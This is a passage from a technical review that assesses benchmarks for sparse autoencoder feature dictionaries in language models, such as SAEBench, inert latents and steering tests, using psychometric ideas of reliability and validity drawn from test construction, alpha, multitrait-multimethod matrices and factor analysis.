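The original SAEBench results show that improving reconstruction and sparsity, the usual proxies, doesn't reliably improve other measures of SAE quality. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together so that a small set of general latents has to reconstruct activations without help from the more specific ones. At the same L0, Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly lower than TopK SAEs on loss recovered, a measure of reconstruction. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

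Size had a similar effect. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse, and so did SCR for most designs, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on it. Karvonen and colleagues think feature splitting is the likely reason. SCR could also have fallen because zeroing 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, but they report that the pattern persisted when they varied the number of latents zeroed. Gemma Scope's SAEs, with up to a million latents, showed the same trade-off.

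The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared when L0 was above 200. On SCR it didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. On TPP, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy. That seems right, but it also means that a high TPP score alone doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

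### Latents that match a concept but do nothing

Several recent studies test individual latents more directly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Because the features are known, Bal could check whether each one had a latent with a matching direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.90) and whether that latent ever fired when the feature was present. Bal calls a matching latent that never fires "causally inert", because ablating it changes nothing.

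In a rerun under stricter controls, all 22 features had a match in a well-trained TopK SAE, but two of the matches were inert. In the rerun of a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features had a match, and three of those matches were inert. The abstract also gives a misleading figure of 77% for features that pass the 0.90 bar. That figure refers to 17 of the 22 best matches in the original run of the poor SAE, and Bal names only one of those 17 as passing the bar.

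The two inert matches in the good SAE occur because the toy network stores some pairs of features as opposites on one axis, like the two features stored as their difference. The SAE learned one latent for each such axis, and because latents can't be negative, each latent fires for only one of the two features. Bal's matching rule ignores sign, so the other feature gets a cosine similarity above 0.999 with a latent that never fires for it. A rule that required the latent to point the same way as the feature would have recorded a gap instead. Pushing the latent below zero still produces the missing feature, so researchers could steer a concept through a dictionary that gives them no way to monitor it.

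Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was inert. The study shows that the problem can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often, because it has a single author, a toy network and small counts.

Guo and colleagues studied latents that do fire. They tested four model-SAE pairs, with models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. On "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical search ranked as most relevant barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd changed the activation much less, but raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results show a similar pattern.

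For each ablation, Guo and colleagues compared two predictions of its effect. One came from a linear probe fitted to the latent's direction and the model's output across ordinary prompts. The other multiplied the change in the activation by the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to the activation. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly 91–97% of the time, depending on the model, against 17–35% for the probe. The probe's figure is below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it missed many latents' effects on earlier tokens. A probe on all the tokens fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

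A feature with a clear meaning doesn't necessarily have an effect either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each an interpretability score from SAEBench. They also steered the models with 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model judge whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering agreed weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

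Steering scores roughly doubled or better when latents were chosen by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that runs to 2. Some of the gain may be luck, since Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents and kept the best for each SAE. Interpretability didn't predict the percentage gain (tau was −0.069, with a 95% interval that includes zero). This doesn't quite support their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant among the most effective latents, because a percentage gain also depends on how badly the SAE did before. Poor steering is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the dictionary, since a better choice of latents from the same dictionary can work much better.

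A latent with a large average effect may not affect the output consistently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites findings that the effects of steering can vary across prompts and that steering sometimes pushes the output in the wrong direction. It proposes comparing a latent's effects across contexts instead of averaging them.

### Are the edited activations realistic?

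All these tests put the model into states it might never reach by itself. Strong steering may change the output because the activation is abnormal, rather than because the latent controls that output in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds to those activations.

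Testing on ordinary prompts can't settle which it is. Guo and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs on every natural activation and still respond differently when pushed in a direction along which natural activations never vary. But researchers can check how the effect changes with the size of the push. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount scaled to the latent's highest observed activity, the gradient almost always predicted the right sign of the effect. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. So the objection is a much bigger problem for strong steering than for moderate steering.

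SAEBench's unlearning test is especially likely to create unnatural activations, since it forces latents to large negative values that they can never take naturally. Zeroing a latent is milder because most latents are zero on most inputs, but it can still create an unnatural combination, such as an activation that represents the word "short" but not its first letter. Patching in a complete activation from a real prompt, as Makelov and colleagues did to check their edits, avoids most of this problem at the patched layer.

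Another remedy is to follow the shape of the natural activations. Activations for the weekdays, for example, form a circle, so a straight line between two opposite days passes through the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curve instead. Researchers must map the curve first, so the method works only for concepts they already have in mind.

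Unrealistic activations can also make a dictionary's coverage look better than it is. The necessity test gives the model the average activation plus the dictionary's error. If the model fails because this mixture is abnormal, the score will be high even when the dictionary has missed something the task needs. Makelov and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging only over prompts from the task, which keeps the grammar and general meaning intact, but the error may still be hard for the model to use without the reconstruction that normally accompanies it.

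## How do psychologists build a test battery and show that it is valid?

Researchers who test feature dictionaries have no answer key, and psychologists have had the same problem for over a century. Nobody can directly observe a person's intelligence or anxiety to check it against a test score. Psychometrics, the field that grew out of this problem, studies how to build tests and find out what their scores mean. Psychologists call the unobserved quality a test is meant to measure a construct, and each task an item. A battery is a set of items or whole tests that together sample a defined domain.

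### Building a test

Construction starts with the domain. Suppose a school authority wants to test the arithmetic of eleven-year-olds. Before writing any questions, it has to decide whether arithmetic includes word problems and measurement, and how much each should count. It records these decisions in a blueprint, which fixes how many items will come from each part of the domain:

| | Plain calculation | Word problems |
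|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 10 | 6 |
| Fractions and decimals | 8 | 6 |
| Measurement | 4 | 6 |

A test has content validity if its items are a good sample of the domain. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains that test makers usually establish this by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically within it. *Unified validity and threats*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends using an outline of the test to detect both missing content and content that doesn't belong. If the outline for an arithmetic test omits part of arithmetic, however, checking the test against it won't reveal that gap.

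Item writers then produce more items than the test needs, often two or three times as many. Loevinger (1957) distinguished this pool of written items from the universe of possible ones. She wanted the pool to be broader than the test makers' theory of the construct, because pilot data can show that an item doesn't belong but can't make up for one that nobody wrote. Expert reviewers check that each item fits its cell in the blueprint, has one right answer, and doesn't depend on anything irrelevant, such as knowing how cricket is scored.

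The makers then pilot the items on a few hundred pupils and calculate two numbers for each item. Difficulty is the share of pupils, p, who get the item right. Discrimination is the correlation between success on the item and the total score on the other items. An item that 98% of pupils get right does little to tell them apart, since the variance of a right-or-wrong item is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed but only about 0.02 when 98% do. If strong pupils do no better on an item than weak ones, it may be ambiguous or test something else. Makers usually drop both kinds of item.

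Dropping items also changes what the test samples. If most of the very easy items are whole-number calculations, removing them nearly empties a cell of the blueprint, and the makers should replace them with other items that fit that cell. Whether to drop an item also depends on the purpose of the test. An item that everyone passes is useless for ranking pupils, but it belongs in a test of whether they have mastered the whole domain.

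Finally, the makers try the finished test on fresh data, because some of the best items in the pilot may have been chosen by luck. If 100 pupils in a pilot answered 200 items by tossing a coin, some items would correlate with school grades by chance. A test made from the best 20 would correlate at about 0.6 with grades in the pilot and at about zero in any new group. In the same way, one latent among thousands can match a concept by chance.

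### Reliability

A test score mixes something stable about the person with errors due to guessing, tiredness or the particular questions asked. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part. If stable differences between pupils have a variance of 100 and errors have a variance of 25, reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. In a group of pupils who are more alike, with a stable variance of 25, the same test has a reliability of 0.5. Reliability therefore depends on the group taking the test as well as on the test itself.

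Psychologists can't observe the stable part of a score by itself, so they estimate reliability from agreement between measurements. To estimate retest reliability, they give people the same test twice and correlate the scores. People may remember their answers, which raises the correlation, or may themselves change between tests, which lowers it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that whether high stability is desirable depends on the theory of the construct. For example, scores on a measure of passing moods should change over time.

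Parallel forms are two versions of a test with different items written from the same blueprint, which keeps people from answering the second version from memory. Language model researchers do the equivalent by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

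Internal consistency needs only one sitting, because it compares the items with one another. The usual measure is alpha. In its standardised form, for k items with a mean correlation of r between pairs, it is

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula for alpha comes from adding up variances. If every item has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r, the total score has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, of which k²r comes from what the items share. Alpha is the shared variance divided by the total variance. As a test gets longer, the shared variance grows with the square of the number of items, so it soon exceeds the variance specific to individual items.

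Five items with a mean correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 1.0/1.8, or about 0.56. With the same mean correlation, 113 items, the number of tasks in the largest collection used on Gemma 2, have an alpha of 22.6/23.4, or about 0.97. Psychologists often treat an alpha of 0.9 as excellent, but a long enough test can reach it with weakly related items.

A high alpha doesn't even show that a test measures a single thing. If a test has 50 arithmetic items and 50 spelling items, and items of the same kind correlate at 0.4 while arithmetic and spelling are uncorrelated, the mean correlation over all pairs is about 0.2 and alpha is 0.96. The total score is very consistent, but it doesn't describe a person's arithmetic or spelling ability.

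Answers can also be consistent across items because of a response habit rather than the trait being tested, and this raises alpha. Cronbach and Meehl cite a test of reasoning about data whose scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Language models asked to play survey respondents show an extreme version of this problem. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) warn that the models' answers are too coherent, which makes internal consistency look better than data from real people would justify.

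Trying to raise alpha can also do harm. Cronbach and Meehl write, "High internal consistency may lower validity." If the makers of the arithmetic test keep discarding the items that correlate least with the rest, they may discard the word problems first. The remaining items would correlate more strongly with each other but cover less of arithmetic.

Reliability matters because an unreliable score can't measure anything well. Apart from sampling error, a score's correlation with any other variable can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For the five-item test, that limit is about 0.75.

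### What a score means

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, the same arithmetic test could be valid for deciding which pupils need extra lessons but not for choosing future engineers. *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018) quotes this definition but notes that none satisfies everyone in the debate.

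Before the 1950s, psychologists often defined a test's validity as its correlation with an outside criterion. Early intelligence tests won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. But if a child now scores 135 and three teachers call him stupid, psychologists don't conclude that the test has failed. Cronbach and Meehl use this example to argue that a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. They compare the test to the thermometer, which people first accepted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but which proved far more consistent than that sense.

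They proposed judging such tests by a nomological network, a set of laws that link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their imaginary example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and patients with anxiety disorders should score high. If it measures ambition, it should correlate with career goals. The test correlates at 0.45 with the ratings, the patients score as expected, and the correlation with career goals is negligible. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation much better than any one of them could.

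Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, rather than declare it valid or invalid. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and, in theory, creativity is independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative lower bound of 36% on the relevant share, so the true share probably lies between 36% and 84%. The lower bound is tentative because the test and the puzzle might have something other than creativity in common.

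The approach is demanding, and a failed prediction doesn't show whether the test or the theory is at fault. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow the advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to give researchers a practical method, which the nomological network lacked. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may correlate because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "agree" on everything. To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least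 two methods.

One of their examples tests knowledge of mechanical facts and of electrical facts, each with verbal and pictorial questions. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | Verbal, mechanical | Verbal, electrical | Pictorial, mechanical | Pictorial, electrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, mechanical | (0.89) | | | |
| Verbal, electrical | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
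| Pictorial, mechanical | **0.61** | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Pictorial, electrical | 0.49 | **0.51** | 0.64 | (0.67) |

Convergent validity requires measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate, and here the correlations are 0.61 and 0.51 (in bold). Discriminant validity requires measures of different traits to correlate less. Measures that share neither trait nor method correlate at 0.45 and 0.49. Both bold values are higher, although 0.51 is only slightly so.

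The table fails a stricter comparison. Verbal mechanical scores correlate more with verbal electrical scores (0.63) than with pictorial mechanical scores (0.61), so the form of the question matters at least as much as its subject. Campbell and Fiske report another psychologist's estimate that 61% of the systematic variance is common to all four tests, 21.5% is due to verbal or pictorial form, and only 11.5% to mechanical or electrical content. The large common part might be general technical competence, or it might be skill at multiple-choice tests, since all four used that format. Only a method less similar to these four tests could distinguish the two explanations.

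They also ask that the correlations among traits follow the same pattern whichever methods are used, but testing this requires at least three traits.

Most of the published tables they found looked worse. In one, fellow pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Pupils who liked a classmate probably rated him highly on everything, so the ratings alone are weak evidence that courtesy and honesty go together.

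A test can also fail because it correlates too well with a test of something else. The three parts of a social intelligence test from the 1930s correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of an ordinary mental ability test at 0.31 to 0.48. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data provide no evidence that social intelligence is a separate dimension.

Their comparisons are informal, and later researchers built statistical models to separate traits from methods. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the most faithful of these models often fail to produce a usable solution, even on data simulated to suit them, and that experts still disagree about which to use. Marsh and colleagues prefer to keep the original comparisons, correct the correlations for measurement error, and add significance tests. They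 also treat the "method" as potentially interesting in its own right. For example, they study motivation and achievement across five school subjects, where a researcher might want to know about differences between physics and biology.

### Missing content and irrelevant content

In 1989, Samuel Messick combined the earlier strands by treating validity as one overall judgment based on many kinds of evidence. He described two general ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when an arithmetic test has no fractions. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also depend on something outside the construct, as when long-winded questions make an arithmetic test partly a test of reading.

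Avoiding one problem can make the other worse. Leaving word problems out of an arithmetic test underrepresents arithmetic, but including them makes scores depend partly on reading ability. Underrepresentation is harder to detect from scores. An arithmetic test without fractions can have a high alpha, produce stable scores, and correlate strongly with other tests that omit fractions. Someone has to compare the items with the domain to notice the gap.

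The 2014 edition of the *Standards* builds on Messick's view and, in Lin's summary, lists five sources of validity evidence. The examples below apply them to the arithmetic test.

| Evidence | Question | A result that would count against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items sample the domain? | The test has no fractions |
| Response processes | Do people reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes? | Many wrong answers come from misreading the question |
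| Internal structure | Do the items correlate in the pattern the theory predicts? | Success on fractions is unrelated to success on other items |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts? | Scores agree better with a reading test than with another arithmetic test |
| Consequences | What follows from interpreting and using the scores this way? | Schools put able pupils with poor English in remedial classes |

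These are five kinds of evidence about validity, not five separate kinds of validity, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adapts the list to studies of language models and asks for more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers mainly needs to show that it sorts them accurately, while one who claims that the model has a personality needs nearly all of the evidence in the table.

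### Factor analysis

Evidence about internal structure often comes from factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved factors. It writes each person's score on test j as

xⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + uⱼ

F₁ and F₂ are the person's levels on the factors, and uⱼ is the part of the score specific to this test. λⱼ₁ is the test's loading on the first factor, which measures how strongly the score depends on that factor. If the tests share only one factor and all scores are standardised, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

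Researchers must choose how many factors to use. Adding factors never worsens the fit to the correlations, but eventually the added factors describe noise. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers instead specify in advance which tests load on which factors, then compare how well several such models fit the data.

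*Construct Identification in the Neuropsychological Battery* (Bilder, Widaman and colleagues, 2022) fitted factor models to the test records of patients at four American clinics. The study enrolled 5,000 people, but each analysis used only the 535 to 1,911 who had taken the relevant tests. For the ten core parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test, the study compared models with one to four factors. Each model with two or more factors also had a general factor above them. A model's fit is close when its Tucker-Lewis index is at least 0.95 and its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is at most 0.05.

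| Factors below the general factor | Tucker-Lewis index | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| None (one factor only) | 0.840 | 0.099 |
| Two | 0.883 | 0.085 |
| Three | 0.948 | 0.057 |
| Four | 0.985 | 0.031 |

The four factors are verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The publisher had found nearly the same structure in 2,200 people from its standardisation sample, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one group. Two of the researchers work for that publisher, though the analysis doesn't obviously depend on their judgment.

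Even when the number of factors is settled, the correlations between tests don't determine what the factors are. Suppose two verbal tests load at 0.8 on a verbal factor and zero on a spatial factor, and two spatial tests do the reverse. The same tests can also be described with a "general" factor and a "verbal rather than spatial" factor. The verbal tests then load at 0.57 on both, and the spatial tests load at 0.57 on the general factor and −0.57 on the other. Both descriptions give a correlation of 0.64 between the two verbal tests and zero between a verbal and a spatial test, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

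Moving between such descriptions is called rotation, and some rotations allow factors to correlate. Researchers usually pick the rotation in which each test loads strongly on only a few factors, because it is easiest to interpret. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the chosen factors are real mechanisms. Cronbach and Meehl mention the alternative of treating factors as a convenient frame of reference, like the axes on a map.

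### Factors depend on what enters the battery

Factor analysis can find a factor only if several tests in the battery depend on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge, finding similarities, reaction time and two simple perceptual tasks. The first four correlate, so the researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then someone adds a coloured-block puzzle with mimed instructions, and it loads strongly on the same factor. This rules out the researcher's interpretation, even though none of the original scores has changed.

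For example, personality researchers who follow the lexical approach assume that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter, so they treat the dictionary as a universe of items. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected about 18,000 English words for describing people and judged that about 4,500 of them named stable traits. Later researchers shortened the list, asked people to rate themselves or others on the remaining words, and factor-analysed the ratings. Many of these studies found five factors, now known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and openness or intellect.

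The number of factors depends partly on which words researchers keep. Most had removed strongly evaluative words such as "evil" and "excellent". When Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller kept them, they found seven factors, including one for very positive and one for very negative self-descriptions. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared studies in seven languages and argued for six factors, the additional one being honesty and humility. A dictionary is a much better source of items than one psychologist's imagination, but like a catalogue of known concepts, it can't supply a trait that people never named.

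Bilder and colleagues used data from ordinary clinical practice, and their clinics had enough data on only three parts of a battery for executive function, the set of abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress habits. Other researchers had found an "abstraction" factor in this battery. Bilder and colleagues did not, and they say they were unlikely to, because they had left out the sorting, proverb and other tests that would reveal it. Their result therefore does not show that the patients' abilities had no such dimension.

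Factors also depend on who takes the tests. When Bilder and colleagues added a factor for inhibition and switching, fit improved in the patients (the Tucker-Lewis index rose from 0.975 to 0.990) but worsened in the healthy standardisation sample (it fell from 0.942 to 0.89). A separate factor for recognising previously seen material was also stronger in the patients. Its three loadings were between 0.16 and 0.34 in healthy people, while the paper gives 0.36 to 0.69 for patients in one passage and 0.50 to 0.77 in another. The researchers think that brain disease made these abilities vary more independently. If almost everyone in a sample has an intact ability, scores on it vary too little for factor analysis to identify it as a separate factor.

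The study also illustrates how little reliability depends on coverage. Bilder and colleagues suggest shortening the WAIS-IV by 11 to 16 minutes by dropping two of its ten core parts. One of these is Information, a set of general knowledge questions. Without it, alpha for verbal comprehension would fall only from 0.88 to 0.87, and without both parts, alpha for the general factor would fall from 0.941 to 0.935. This may well be sensible for a clinic that wants an overall score. But the shorter test would have no general knowledge questions, and someone who looked only at alpha would hardly notice.

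### Can correlations show what a test measures?

Denny Borsboom and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2004. As Lin summarises it, they hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. On this realist view, a test can fit into a network of correlations without measuring the attribute it is named after.

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability, vocabulary and years of schooling, much as a reading test does. But shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, because teaching a child to read doesn't affect the size of her feet. Researchers would see this if they controlled for age. With a less familiar construct, they may not know which variable to control for, and can mistake a correlate of the construct for a measure of it.

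In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can behave as if they shared a general factor when no such factor exists. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then have about 25 abilities in common and correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis will find one general factor, with a loading of about 0.71 for every test. A single general ability would produce the same correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations which account is true.

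Cronbach and Meehl's programme was never limited to correlations, so this criticism applies to it less than it may seem. They also recommend watching how people solve the items, and intervening to see whether scores change. They cite a finding that after brain surgery, patients did worse on a maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. The maze test's inventor took this as evidence that it was a better measure of planning. An experiment like this can rule out some explanations that fit the correlations equally well. But it can't by itself establish that the maze test measures planning, since surgery may also have affected the patients' attention or patience.

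## Are the present tests of feature dictionaries reliable and valid?

Psychologists expect a test to give stable scores and to measure what it is meant to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies similar standards to SAEBench, the usual benchmark for comparing SAE designs. The audit covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. Chanin is one of SAEBench's developers, so has no obvious reason to discredit it.

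### Does a dictionary get the same score twice?

Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any difference between the scores is noise in the metric. The table shows this noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Metric | Mean score | Noise | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
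| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is for a researcher who scores two SAEs once each. If a single run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, a difference must be 2.78 times this standard deviation, or about 3.93s, to be significant at the 5% level. A gap of 0.005 on the 113 tasks is therefore no reason to prefer one SAE to another.

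TPP is even noisier when ten latents are zeroed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. The noise is 39% of the mean score of 0.025, so by the same formula two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, more than the mean score itself. Averaging several runs lowers this threshold, but by less than the paper states. For three runs of each SAE, its formula gives about 2.3s, not the 1.6s in the text.

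RAVEL's overall score is more stable than its two parts. The score for making the intended change varied by 2.8% between runs, and the score for preserving other facts varied by 2.5%. Their average can only be so steady if one rises when the other falls. A researcher who cares about only one of them should expect much more noise than the table shows.

Reliability, as psychologists define it, depends on how much the test-takers differ as well as on how noisy the test is. If the true scores of the SAEs being compared vary only as much as the noise does, reliability is 0.5, however small the noise is.

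The latents active on a word can also change with its context. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put adjectives in front of nouns, so that "This is a shovel" might become "This is a yellow shovel", and compared the latents active on the noun. They found a substantial mismatch between how much people think the concept has changed and how much the set of active latents changes. If the dictionary simply listed the concepts present, the latents for "shovel" would have stayed on and some latents for "yellow" would have joined them. Some of the mismatch may come from the language model, whose activation on "shovel" depends on the words before it. Even so, a catalogue test that used only bare nouns could credit a dictionary with latents that switch off in longer phrases.

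### Can the metrics separate similar dictionaries?

Researchers often use SAEBench to choose between SAEs that differ in a single setting. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step sampled. Chanin trained each version three times from different random starts and scored every run at nine points during training. Chanin could then split the variance of each score into differences between versions, differences between random starts, and fluctuation within a run.

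In simulations of pure noise, the version of the SAE explained more than 20% of the variance in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. In the real data, it explained more than 20% for only seven of the 34 scores Chanin examined. Four of the seven were basic statistics, such as squared error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and probing on the 113 tasks with k = 1 and k = 5. Even for these three, the version explained only about a quarter of the variance.

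Chanin treats differences between random starts as noise, but two SAEs from different starts are different dictionaries, and one may really be better. For probing on five datasets with k = 1, the random start accounts for 71% of the variance and the version for 5%. A researcher who trains each version once will learn almost nothing about which version is best, though the scores might still describe those particular dictionaries accurately.

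Chanin also measured how well the metrics agree on rankings. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on four SAEs that differed a lot (two designs, each at two levels of sparsity) and 0.08 on the four similar SAEs. Psychologists would call the low agreement on similar SAEs poor convergent validity, but noise alone could explain most of it. If two metrics each have a reliability of 0.1, their expected correlation is at most 0.1, even if they measure the same thing.

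Individual disagreements deserve even less weight. Chanin points out that five-dataset probing ranked the four similar SAEs differently with k = 1 than with k = 10, with a rank correlation of −0.4. But 9 of the 24 possible rankings of four SAEs correlate at −0.4 or lower with any given ranking, so more than a third of random pairs of rankings would disagree at least this badly.

SCR and TPP scores can also fall as an SAE trains, which is a further problem. TPP fell during training on all four of the very different SAEs when 50 or more latents were zeroed, but rose on all four when ten were zeroed. SCR with ten latents zeroed fell on two of them. Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that the metric measures something other than quality. That is probably right for most of the decline, but it assumes that training improves a dictionary in every respect. Absorption lowers the training loss,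 so longer training could make a dictionary better at reconstruction but worse at separating concepts.

### Five datasets or 113 tasks?

The original SAEBench probing metric uses five datasets. The later version uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, and it did better on every comparison below.

| | 5 datasets, k = 1 | 113 tasks, k = 1 | 5 datasets, k = 5 | 113 tasks, k = 5 |
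|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between reruns | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Share of variance due to the SAE version | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation between random starts | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The newer version is longer, which psychologists would expect to make it more reliable. It also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise each probe's weights, trying several penalties on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin credits both changes without separating their effects. If only the number of tasks mattered, noise should fall by a factor of about 4.8, the square root of 113/5. It fell by a factor of about 9 with k = 1 and less than 2 with k = 5.

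The improvement also depends on k. With k = 16, one of the settings Kantamneni and colleagues used, the version explained 17% of the variance, and each of the three random starts had a different winner. The 113 tasks are a better sample of concepts than five only to the extent that they test different things, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that several of them can be solved from the length of the text.

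### A benchmark with a known answer

A metric could be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check whether it measures the right thing, researchers need dictionaries of known quality. For this purpose, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces an artificial substitute for a language model's activations. It has 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768-dimensional space. For each example, a program switches on about 34 features, multiplies each one's direction by a chosen strength, and passes only the sum to the SAE.

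The features imitate some of the structure of real concepts. Some are much more common than others. About two thirds belong to trees, where a feature can be on only if its parent is on, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent cannot be on at the same time.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they believe that SAEs for real language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this size can give at most a quarter of the features a latent of their own. Two scores measure its true quality:

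- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.
- The true F1 compares when each latent fires with when its best-matching feature is on, and averages over the latents.

Neither score measures coverage of all 16,384 features. A dictionary that contained exact copies of the 4,096 most common features and nothing else would score 1.0 on both while missing the other 12,288. Chanin's test of whether SAEBench metrics follow true quality therefore concerns how well the latents match real features, not how many features have no latent.

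The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents but reconstruct relatively poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, reconstruct best but have poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. The SAEs apparently used the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

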